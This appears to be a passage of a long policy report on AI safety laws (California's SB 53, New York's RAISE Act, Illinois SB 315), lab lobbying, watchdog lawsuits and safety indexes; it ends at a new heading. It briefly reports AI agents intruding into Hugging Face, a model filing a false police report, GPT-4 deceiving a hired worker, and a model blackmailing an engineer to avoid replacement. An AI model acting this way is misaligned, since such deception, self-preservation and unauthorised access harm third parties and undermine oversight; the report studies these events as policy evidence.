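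An index can give a company a bad grade for promising or publishing too little, which a complaint about a broken promise cannot do. But its grades don't measure legal compliance, so a company can get a failing grade without breaking any law, and the highest-graded company can still violate its own framework.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in a single case. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which private groups can invoke if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the staff time an organization spends countering an unfair practice can count as such a loss. The groups can ask for a court order but not for civil penalties. Bonta sued only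 OpenAI, in the same San Francisco court, four days after the nonprofits did (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Suing all five companies spares the nonprofits from choosing a defendant, but it does not give them equal evidence against each one. The first paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes five incidents involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including the Hugging Face intrusion and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint's introduction cites Google's and Meta's own warnings about advanced AI, but no specific incident at either company.

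### What pollution complaints suggest

Environmental groups have more experience with this kind of work, and often better data. China requires large polluters to publish readings from automatic emissions monitors. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues used these readings in a nationwide experiment. When a plant exceeded its legal limit, they randomly assigned whether citizens would complain about it, and whether publicly or privately.

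Public complaints to regulators on the social media site Weibo reduced plants' violations by 62 percent compared with plants that drew no complaint. Private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when researchers added likes and shares to a public complaint. If AI regulators respond in the same way, watchdogs should publish their complaints with the company's name rather than rely on California's confidential reporting page.

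The researchers also varied the share of violators that drew complaints in each area, and found no sign that improvements at the plants named in complaints came at the expense of others. A group that can investigate only one lab may therefore be able to file a complaint without making officials neglect the rest. But Chinese pollution inspectors handle many routine violations, and a small office with few AI specialists might have to drop one case to take another.

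The experiment was possible because every plant had a numerical limit and a public record of its emissions. The US Clean Water Act gives citizens similar information about water pollution by requiring companies to measure and report their discharges. It also lets citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. AI watchdogs have no comparable measurements for every lab, and they cannot sue under SB 53.

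### A basic check of every developer

SB 53 makes it easier to compare companies' disclosures, because every large frontier developer has the same publishing duties. A watchdog can check whether each company has a framework, whether every new frontier model has a report, and whether the report summarizes the company's risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. If five companies each release four new frontier models a year and each check takes a day, one person can check all 20 in about a month.

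A company cannot escape this check by making vague promises, because a missing report is a violation however the company worded its framework. The watchdog can check all five companies this way, but it would have to choose among them for deeper investigations, since a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex can take weeks of work on a single line of text.

How much a basic check can reveal depends partly on how California implements SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices the state faces. If every framework had to include measurable thresholds and the results of specified tests, a watchdog could compare the companies' conduct as well as their documents.

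## Whether campaigns for AI laws have to name companies

Watchdogs can accuse a developer of breaking SB 53 only because advocates got California to pass it. The common-rule argument holds only if advocates can win such laws without singling out companies. Advocates in California and Illinois mostly did this until the summer of 2026, but much of their evidence came from test results that labs had published for their own models.

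### Four ways to name a company

An advocate can cite a company's failure as evidence that a law is needed, name a company that opposes the bill, praise one that supports it, or rank every company on the same scale. These tactics have different effects on the choice of which labs to criticize, though people often treat them as one.

Advocates who cite a failure at an AI lab when campaigning for a law are again choosing which lab to criticize. They will find more failures at labs that disclose more.

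Advocates have fewer choices to make about which companies to criticize if they name those that fight their bill, because the companies select themselves. In September 2026, for example, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Advocates can ask whether a company fought the bill regardless of how careful the company is. This test is harder to apply when companies leave the lobbying to trade groups. The Future of Life Institute recorded Google's opposition to SB 53 only through TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, so advocates would have to decide whether to blame Google for TechNet's position.

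A group can thank a lab for endorsing its bill without criticizing any other company. But the group may hesitate to attack that lab's safety record later, and the lab can quote the praise in its defense.

Ranking every company comes closest to avoiding the choice of which ones to criticize. Someone still has to decide what to measure, and journalists will decide which results to write about.

### What the campaigns cited before July 2026

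Supporters of SB 1047 mainly warned of harms that had not happened. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California told Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports, and some technology executives called them science fiction. The legislature passed the bill anyway. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any state law to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

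Senator Scott Wiener built the next campaign around experts Governor Newsom had chosen. Their working group published its final report in June 2025, and three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits several California developers with "industry-leading safety practices" and criticizes none.

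The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used more specific evidence in its analysis of the bill, some of it from researchers. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a 2022 experiment, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

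Other examples came from the labs' own safety reports. OpenAI's GPT-4 had pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. An Anthropic model had blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. The committee also quoted Google and OpenAI, each of which had reported that a model was close to one of its own danger thresholds. The committee did not accuse these companies of wrongdoing. It could name them only because they had published their results, so it had nothing to quote from labs that ran no such tests or kept them secret.

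To explain why voluntary disclosure might fail, the committee cited the working group's account of how tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Advocates can use such precedents from other industries to argue for mandatory disclosure without accusing any AI company.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by July 2025, a year before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so that bill did not need a dramatic AI incident to pass either. It later lost its audit requirement during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

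The Illinois campaign for SB 315 again relied on disclosures. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, warned against repeating the hands-off approach lawmakers had taken to social media, the local radio station Rewind 93.5 reports. In the House, Daniel Didech argued more reassuringly that much of the bill closely mirrored existing law in New York and California, as quoted in WAND's *AI regulation*. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, and the governor signed it ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

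### What probably moved the votes

These results suggest that advocates can win a law without exposing a laggard, but the vote counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 before Wiener added its transparency rules. At that stage the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and provided for planning a public computing cluster, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating the labs. The final law also required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

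The companies' positions probably mattered more than any evidence about risk. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, while SB 315 passed almost unanimously after OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it. Legislators who feared driving AI companies out of the state had less reason to worry once two of the largest were asking for the bill.

Illinois is still a good example for people who want to avoid naming companies. Its law requires annual audits, which California and New York had both dropped, and three technology trade groups fought that requirement as premature. Advocates won it without a scandal, but two leading labs supported them, so the campaign is weaker evidence about rules that every leading lab opposes. SB 1047 came closest to such a rule. Its supporters got it through the legislature but could not get the governor to sign it.

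### After the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 gave legislators a real event to cite. The California Assembly held a hearing on it within three weeks. Wiener recalled that people had called him and his allies "doomers" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. California lawmakers questioned AI executives at another hearing in October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

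By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of them would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Political scientists call this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), used the term for sudden, uncommon and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. One of his cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law, and passed one the following year. Nobody had to decide which oil company to use as the example, because the ship belonged to Exxon. A focusing event can determine which company advocates name, though that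 company may not be the one with the worst practices.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon found that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the government's agenda by itself, and usually works by reinforcing a concern that people already had. The intrusion fits this pattern fairly well, because Wiener and Bores had spent years warning about AI models that escape control and had laws ready to strengthen.

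The intrusion has changed legislators' proposals more than the law, since SB 53's definition of a reportable incident appears unchanged. Most of the members of Congress who had called the risks hypothetical declined to comment to Mission Local or did not reply, but two, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna thought the federal government should regulate the kind of training he blamed for the incident. A failure at a named company can therefore make a problem hard to deny without settling which law should address it.

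### The call for a safety pact

On September 3, 2026, the lawmakers behind the three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the intrusion without naming OpenAI. They asked every frontier lab to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify that they kept to it. The framework would slow development of more capable systems until safety research had clearly moved ahead. Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen also signed.

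The statement mentions AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" without identifying whose agents they were. The accompanying press release, Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and adds that OpenAI had just unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It does not mention the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) then gave several paragraphs to OpenAI's failed test. As a result, the public largely heard a story about one company, although the call was addressed to the whole industry.

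The statement is also awkward for the common-rule argument. The people who wrote the laws asked for a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, though they did not want the agreement to replace legislation. If one lab refused to join, critics would have to name it, as with the White House accord.

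Later that month Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. The Future of Life Institute had already pointed out in July that each company endorsing a pause wanted its rivals to stop at the same time, and that none had committed to going first.

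### Whether naming is worth it

The best reason to name a company that falls short is that legislators will ask what problem the bill solves. Suppose a senator asks why the state should require safety reports when the leading labs already publish them. An advocate could reply that a lab might stop, but it would be much harder for the senator to dismiss evidence that a particular lab released a model in March without the report it had promised. Even with an expert report establishing that models are dangerous, it is hard to show that voluntary practice falls short without naming a company.

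Naming one company can also change how others behave. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson estimated that when the US workplace safety agency issued a press release about an employer's violations, compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry improved as much as it would have with 210 extra inspections. If criticism of AI labs had a similar effect, choosing the wrong lab would matter less, because the others would improve too. But those employers knew that an inspector could visit them next. AI labs have less reason to fear enforcement while officials have few specialists and no penalty has been imposed under SB 53.

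One argument against naming companies is that they have political power, and a lab that might have stayed neutral could fight a bill if the campaign for it treats the lab as a villain. Singling out a company can also look partisan. When Wiener spoke to Mission Local, he was running for Congress, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support him. Opponents could question his motives whether he criticized those companies or went easy on them.

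A campaign that cites labs' failures may also punish labs for disclosing them, since those that report their own incidents can already face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. This objection is serious when the campaign cites voluntary disclosures, but much weaker when a victim, a court or a journalist uncovered the failure.

Research on human rights offers some support for both sides. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments publicly criticized for abuses reduced some of them afterward but continued or even increased others. A lab could likewise fix the practice that drew complaints while publishing less about everything else.

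Advocates probably don't need to name individual companies' failures to win disclosure rules that some leading labs already accept. They may need to do so to win rules that would slow those labs down, because they would need public pressure to overcome the companies' opposition. Advocates of the most demanding laws will therefore probably still have to choose which companies to criticize.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

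In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed his employer, Encode, a cosponsor of the bill with three full-time employees. The company asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

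OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over its change from a nonprofit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics, and that subpoenas were a standard way to find out. According to The Decoder, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards. Encode said Musk did not fund it, and it refused to hand over documents.

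Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He wrote that he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about money, but much less well for a demand for Calvin's messages about a state bill or for a list of a watchdog's contacts. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that receives such a demand has to spend scarce time and money on lawyers, and a former employee may hesitate to talk to a group whose messages the company could obtain.

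Calvin's response to the subpoena is some of the clearest evidence on whether campaigners think naming companies helps. The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoena in September, but Calvin held back his detailed account until Newsom had signed SB 53. He told Goldman he did not want the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". He had a strong complaint about a well-known company but judged that making it then would hurt the bill, so legislators voted without hearing it in full. Once the bill was law, he named OpenAI in a thread that spread widely.

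He received the subpoena despite his restraint, at a time when SB 53's supporters were praising the labs' safety practices. Encode had criticized OpenAI elsewhere, over its restructuring, so a group that had never mentioned the company might have avoided a subpoena. The subpoenas did not silence either organization, and by February 2026 both were accusing OpenAI of failing to follow its safety framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune reported. Other groups may have been more easily deterred, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

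Politicians can face retaliation even if they support a general rule and name no company. Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the fund's aim as discouraging AI regulation. But by October 2026 the fund had reported a quarter with no new donations, while funds that favor safety rules had become a major source of money. Legislators who back such rules now have less reason to expect all the spending to be against them.

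### Ranking every company on the same scale

The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes its AI Safety Index, which grades all the leading labs, to create "reputational pressure" on them.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, against fixed standards rather than against one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results for an overall score. An A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The table compares these scores with those from a year earlier.

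| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The indicators and some of the reviewers changed between the two editions, so the small increases may mean little, but xAI's fall is too large to dismiss for that reason. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began. Bad grades have not visibly improved its conduct and may have made it less willing to cooperate. Meta has responded better. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework, but Meta published that framework after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have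 prompted the improvement as much as the index did.

Judging every lab by the same criteria somewhat favors open labs over secretive ones. The institute relies mostly on public information, and it admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a lab that does careful work in private will get a worse grade than it deserves.

However, the ranking does not depend only on the grades for openness. If the published letter grades are averaged without the Information Sharing area, Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai and every other company keeps its place. Secrecy can still lower a company's grades in the other five areas, because reviewers cannot give credit for tests they don't know about.

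The index also overlaps with the campaigns for AI laws. One indicator covers how companies engage with safety regulation, so lobbying against a bill can lower a lab's grade. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which cosponsored SB 53 and received OpenAI's subpoena. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and OpenAI still came second. But a company could use her role as an excuse to dismiss a bad grade, so the institute would be wise to keep people who campaign for particular bills off the panel.

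The institute avoided choosing one company to criticize, but journalists have singled companies out. *It's ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition under a headline about the terrible grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. In July, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) criticized the top-ranked company, Anthropic, under a headline about a reported link between its technology and an attack on a girls' school in Iran.

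A scorecard can reduce its reliance on disclosure by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around refusals. If outsiders can use a lab's model, they can test it this way even if the lab publishes nothing. But they could not have tested the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

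## How developers shaped the text of the laws

Legislators cut SB 53 heavily before passing it, and developers or their trade groups had asked for some of the cuts. This bears on the last premise of the common-rule argument, that a law's text does not favor some developers over others. One worry is that leading companies want strict rules that shut out smaller rivals. Reporters and campaigners in California and New York have alleged nearly the opposite. They say that companies, including careful labs, lobbied until the rules required little of anyone.

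### From SB 1047 to SB 53

An Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 on July 16, 2025, but by September 5 amendments had removed much of what the committee added. The table traces six provisions from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, to the signed law. It draws mainly on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing, and on the committee's September update.

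| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Who asked for the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None | Not on record |
| Revenue test | None | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties | "The tech industry", in part |
| Power to change who is covered | A new state board | Attorney general | Legislature, with a department's advice | Trade groups |
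| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Trade groups |
| Incidents without injury | Many reportable | Several kinds reportable | One kind, under strict conditions | Not on record |
| Highest fine | 30% of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million | Not on record |

The July audit clause would have helped with vague safety plans, because auditors would have listed any promise too unclear to check, as well as checking whether a developer followed its plan. If a lagging developer had promised only to test "as appropriate", it would have had to keep a report listing that promise as unclear, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of audits among changes made "to address opposition concerns", without saying whose. People commenting on the expert working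 group's draft had called AI auditing immature, but those comments were not requests for legislators to delete this clause. Illinois has since required audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

The revenue test has a clearer history. The July committee took its $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. By September the figure was $500 million, and developers below it had lighter duties. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes the lighter duties partly to the tech industry but names no company. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, one of them TechNet, objected to any test based on a developer's size, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model. Even with the higher figure, the final law covered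 the leading labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

In July, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition wrote that the attorney general should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to redefine which developers the law covered, and suggested that a legislative committee could review the definitions every year. The final bill came close to this, with a yearly review that only the legislature can act on. Anthropic, by contrast, had published its view that regulators should be able to update the rules.

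The change to incident reporting proved the most important within a year. The July text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and any model that reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. It would also have required a report if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls. By September, a report of such deception also required showing that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Lawyers later considered that condition the hardest to meet when they asked whether OpenAI had to report its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. The July wording would have made the case for a report much stronger.

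It is unclear who wanted the condition. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked legislators to remove "vague triggers", but did not propose this wording. A Politico report that KQED linked to described the September amendments as made "with apparent input from OpenAI, others". This is some evidence that OpenAI took part in the drafting, but it doesn't show which clauses OpenAI wanted.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe fell from more than 100 to more than 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the higher figure. Some fines rose and others fell. In July, the bill capped the fine for a harmless late report at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix the problem. The final law has no grace period and sets a single maximum of $1 million for any violation, with the amount depending on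 severity. The trade groups complained that a company could now owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

Senator Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked to TechNet. Wiener's staff would not say who had proposed individual edits. The Public Press later reported that when it requested legislative records, officials released letters to committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office, as state law allows.

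In the same article, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a safety group that cosponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage if too many people could reveal confidential information under the whistleblower rules. Encode also took the concern seriously, so it helped defend a cut that other supporters of the bill regretted.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's requests are easier to trace because two of its letters about SB 1047 are public. In the first, dated July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and asked for major changes:

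- The state would require developers to publish safety plans, but would not dictate or enforce what was in them.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.
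- California would not create a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division.
- Developers would have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and the whistleblower rules would not mention contractors.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators accepted every change it proposed. Legislators accepted many of the changes and dropped the new agency. In a letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that state rules for auditors might make audits focus less on safety. Dario Amodei signed the letter but did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

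SB 53 closely resembles the first letter. It lets companies decide what goes in their plans, gives them 15 days to report incidents, leaves contractors unprotected, and creates no new agency. Anthropic did not necessarily write those clauses, since trade groups also wanted contractors removed and Newsom's veto had made any new agency unlikely.

However, SB 53 lacks the liability clause that Anthropic had offered as the replacement for state control over the plans. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It called stronger incentives essential and suggested liability, insurance rules or private regulators, none of which are in SB 53.

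Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further. He said the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing rules would soon be out of date. Wiener was delighted by the endorsement. He said it can be hard to tell where AI companies will come down on safety, but "Never Anthropic", although the company had declined to support his previous bill 14 months earlier.

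### The charge against Anthropic and its answers

Critics began accusing Anthropic of weakening regulation as soon as the first letter circulated. A forum comment titled *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* called it "particularly concerning" that Anthropic proposed punishing companies for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what they must do to prevent them. The concern is reasonable, because a lawsuit over a catastrophe begins after people have died, and a company worth $50 billion that could cause $500 billion in damage has little reason to fear the $450 billion it could not pay. In a list of requests to Anthropic, Zach Stein-Perlman likewise asked the company to stop lobbying against good policy.

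Anthropic mainly answered that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a state agency might order the wrong ones. As evidence, it noted that its leaders had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It also argued that burdensome or illogical rules would turn people against any regulation of catastrophic risk, and blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on supporters who had noticed this too late.

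The argument from ignorance is a good one about the content of safety tests, but it explains less about who should be able to report a danger. Anthropic fairly objected that the contractor clause, as drafted, could cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors. But legislators could have narrowed the clause to contractors who work on safety. Instead they removed contractors entirely, so the law doesn't protect outsiders who test or audit a model, who may be the first to see that something is wrong.

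Anthropic's later conduct also counts in its favor. In 2024 it wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026, not quite two years later, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic had been using the field's immaturity only as an excuse, it probably would have kept doing so. Still, California and New York wrote their laws while Anthropic was arguing for lighter ones.

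### Where the other developers stood

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for other rules to count as compliance | Signed |
| Google | Expressed concerns to Wiener | Took no public position | Signed |
| Meta | Warned that it would make California unfavorable to AI | Did not endorse it before it passed | Refused |

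In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concerned national security and because state rules could drive companies out of California. It thought states should work on problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A ThePrint report covers Google's and Meta's objections.

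A year later OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies from California's rules if they met federal or international ones. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, who doubted that the company cared about consistency and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The final version of SB 53 included a narrow form of this exemption, limited to federal rules on incident reporting. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to extend the law.

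A developer's position on a bill is a poor guide to its safety practices. Elon Musk, whose company xAI later failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. He gave the bill clearer support than Anthropic did.

Critics learn just as little from whether a company "supports regulation." In Massachusetts in 2026, Anthropic backed one AI bill and OpenAI backed another, so both could truthfully say they supported a state law. Critics have to compare what each bill would require of its backer, especially whether anyone outside the company would check that it complied.

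### How California's wording reached New York

The cuts to SB 53 also changed New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and required developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported in early 2026 that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill supported it.

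OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the RAISE bill with California's SB 53. Anthropic took no official position at first, though its cofounder Jack Clark complained on X that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Hochul signed RAISE in December on the condition that legislators rewrite it. The new text removed the ban and cut the fines by 90 percent. About 95 percent of the wording in the provisions it borrowed from SB 53 matched the California law.

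Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had demanded California's approach and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise. The record cannot show whether Hochul acted because of the lobbying or because she wanted the two states' laws to match, which is a respectable reason in itself.

Illinois then adopted the same definition of an incident. A few words added to a California bill in September 2025 will therefore determine what developers must report in three states. Supporters of common rules seldom mention that when states copy one another to treat companies consistently, a company that weakens the first law weakens the others too.

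### Money, existing practice and new jobs

The Public Press found in state records that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. Companies have spent far more on elections. Meta put $65 million into two political committees, which mostly supported California candidates friendly to the industry and opposed AI bills that Meta considered burdensome. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, RAISE's sponsor in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE.

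Money also came from people who wanted stricter rules. Bores cohosted an event with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul while she was considering his bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That was a hundred times what it had spent lobbying on SB 53. Critics who want stronger laws may welcome the help, but a legislator who won partly because of Anthropic's money may hesitate to vote for a rule that Anthropic opposes.

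Developers can influence a law without lobbying, because legislators often start from what companies already do. Encode AI promoted SB 53 as putting the largest developers' voluntary commitments into law. This made the bill hard to attack as unworkable, since several companies already did most of what it required. It also meant the companies had largely set the standard themselves. For example, SB 53 makes outside review optional, as most labs' own policies do.

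Finally, people move between policy work and AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the working group whose report became the basis for SB 53, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence that the earlier work was biased. Cuéllar's group recommended independent evaluation and wide whistleblower protection, and SB 53 provides less of both than the group wanted. But an official who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and companies gain people who know how legislators think.

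### What the companies' involvement was worth

Supporters of SB 53 can rightly answer that developers, and even the trade groups that opposed the bill, know things legislators need to know. The trade groups warned that a revenue test would miss small developers of powerful models and that the bill did not deal properly with companies that modify someone else's model. Both are real gaps in the law. But expertise in building AI helps little in deciding how large a fine should be or whether a contractor deserves protection from retaliation, and developers have a stake in both decisions.

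Anthropic's support may also have helped SB 53 pass. KQED thought at the time that it might help persuade Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 after 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, and within a week the Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. However, the endorsement came three days after the last major cuts to the bill, so nobody can separate its effect from the effect of weakening the bill. Even after the September amendments, the trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further.

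Supporters also expect to strengthen the laws later. Gounardes said he was not satisfied and would try again to fix the reporting rule, and Illinois added audits. But in November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53, and California appears not to have changed its definition of an incident, even after the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's request for a wider law. Passing a weak law first was probably better than passing none, because it gave legislators something to amend. It was a worse choice if the strongest parts of the July draft could have survived, which is impossible to judge because the records are closed.

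An advocacy group that turns from criticizing labs to improving the law therefore still has reason to examine Anthropic, now as a lobbyist. The group could treat all developers alike by asking each to publish every amendment it requests. It would then have to decide whose requests to study most closely, and there is a good case for starting with Anthropic's, because legislators are more likely to trust a company with a reputation for safety than one that openly opposes regulation. The Assembly committee showed such trust when it borrowed Anthropic's revenue figure.

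## Whether safety rules protect leading labs from competitors

Safety advocates complain that Anthropic helped weaken AI laws, while some investors and officials accuse it of wanting strict laws because smaller rivals could not afford to obey them. If those investors and officials are right, critics who campaign for the same rules for all labs are helping the leading ones, perhaps without meaning to.

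### How companies can gain from regulation

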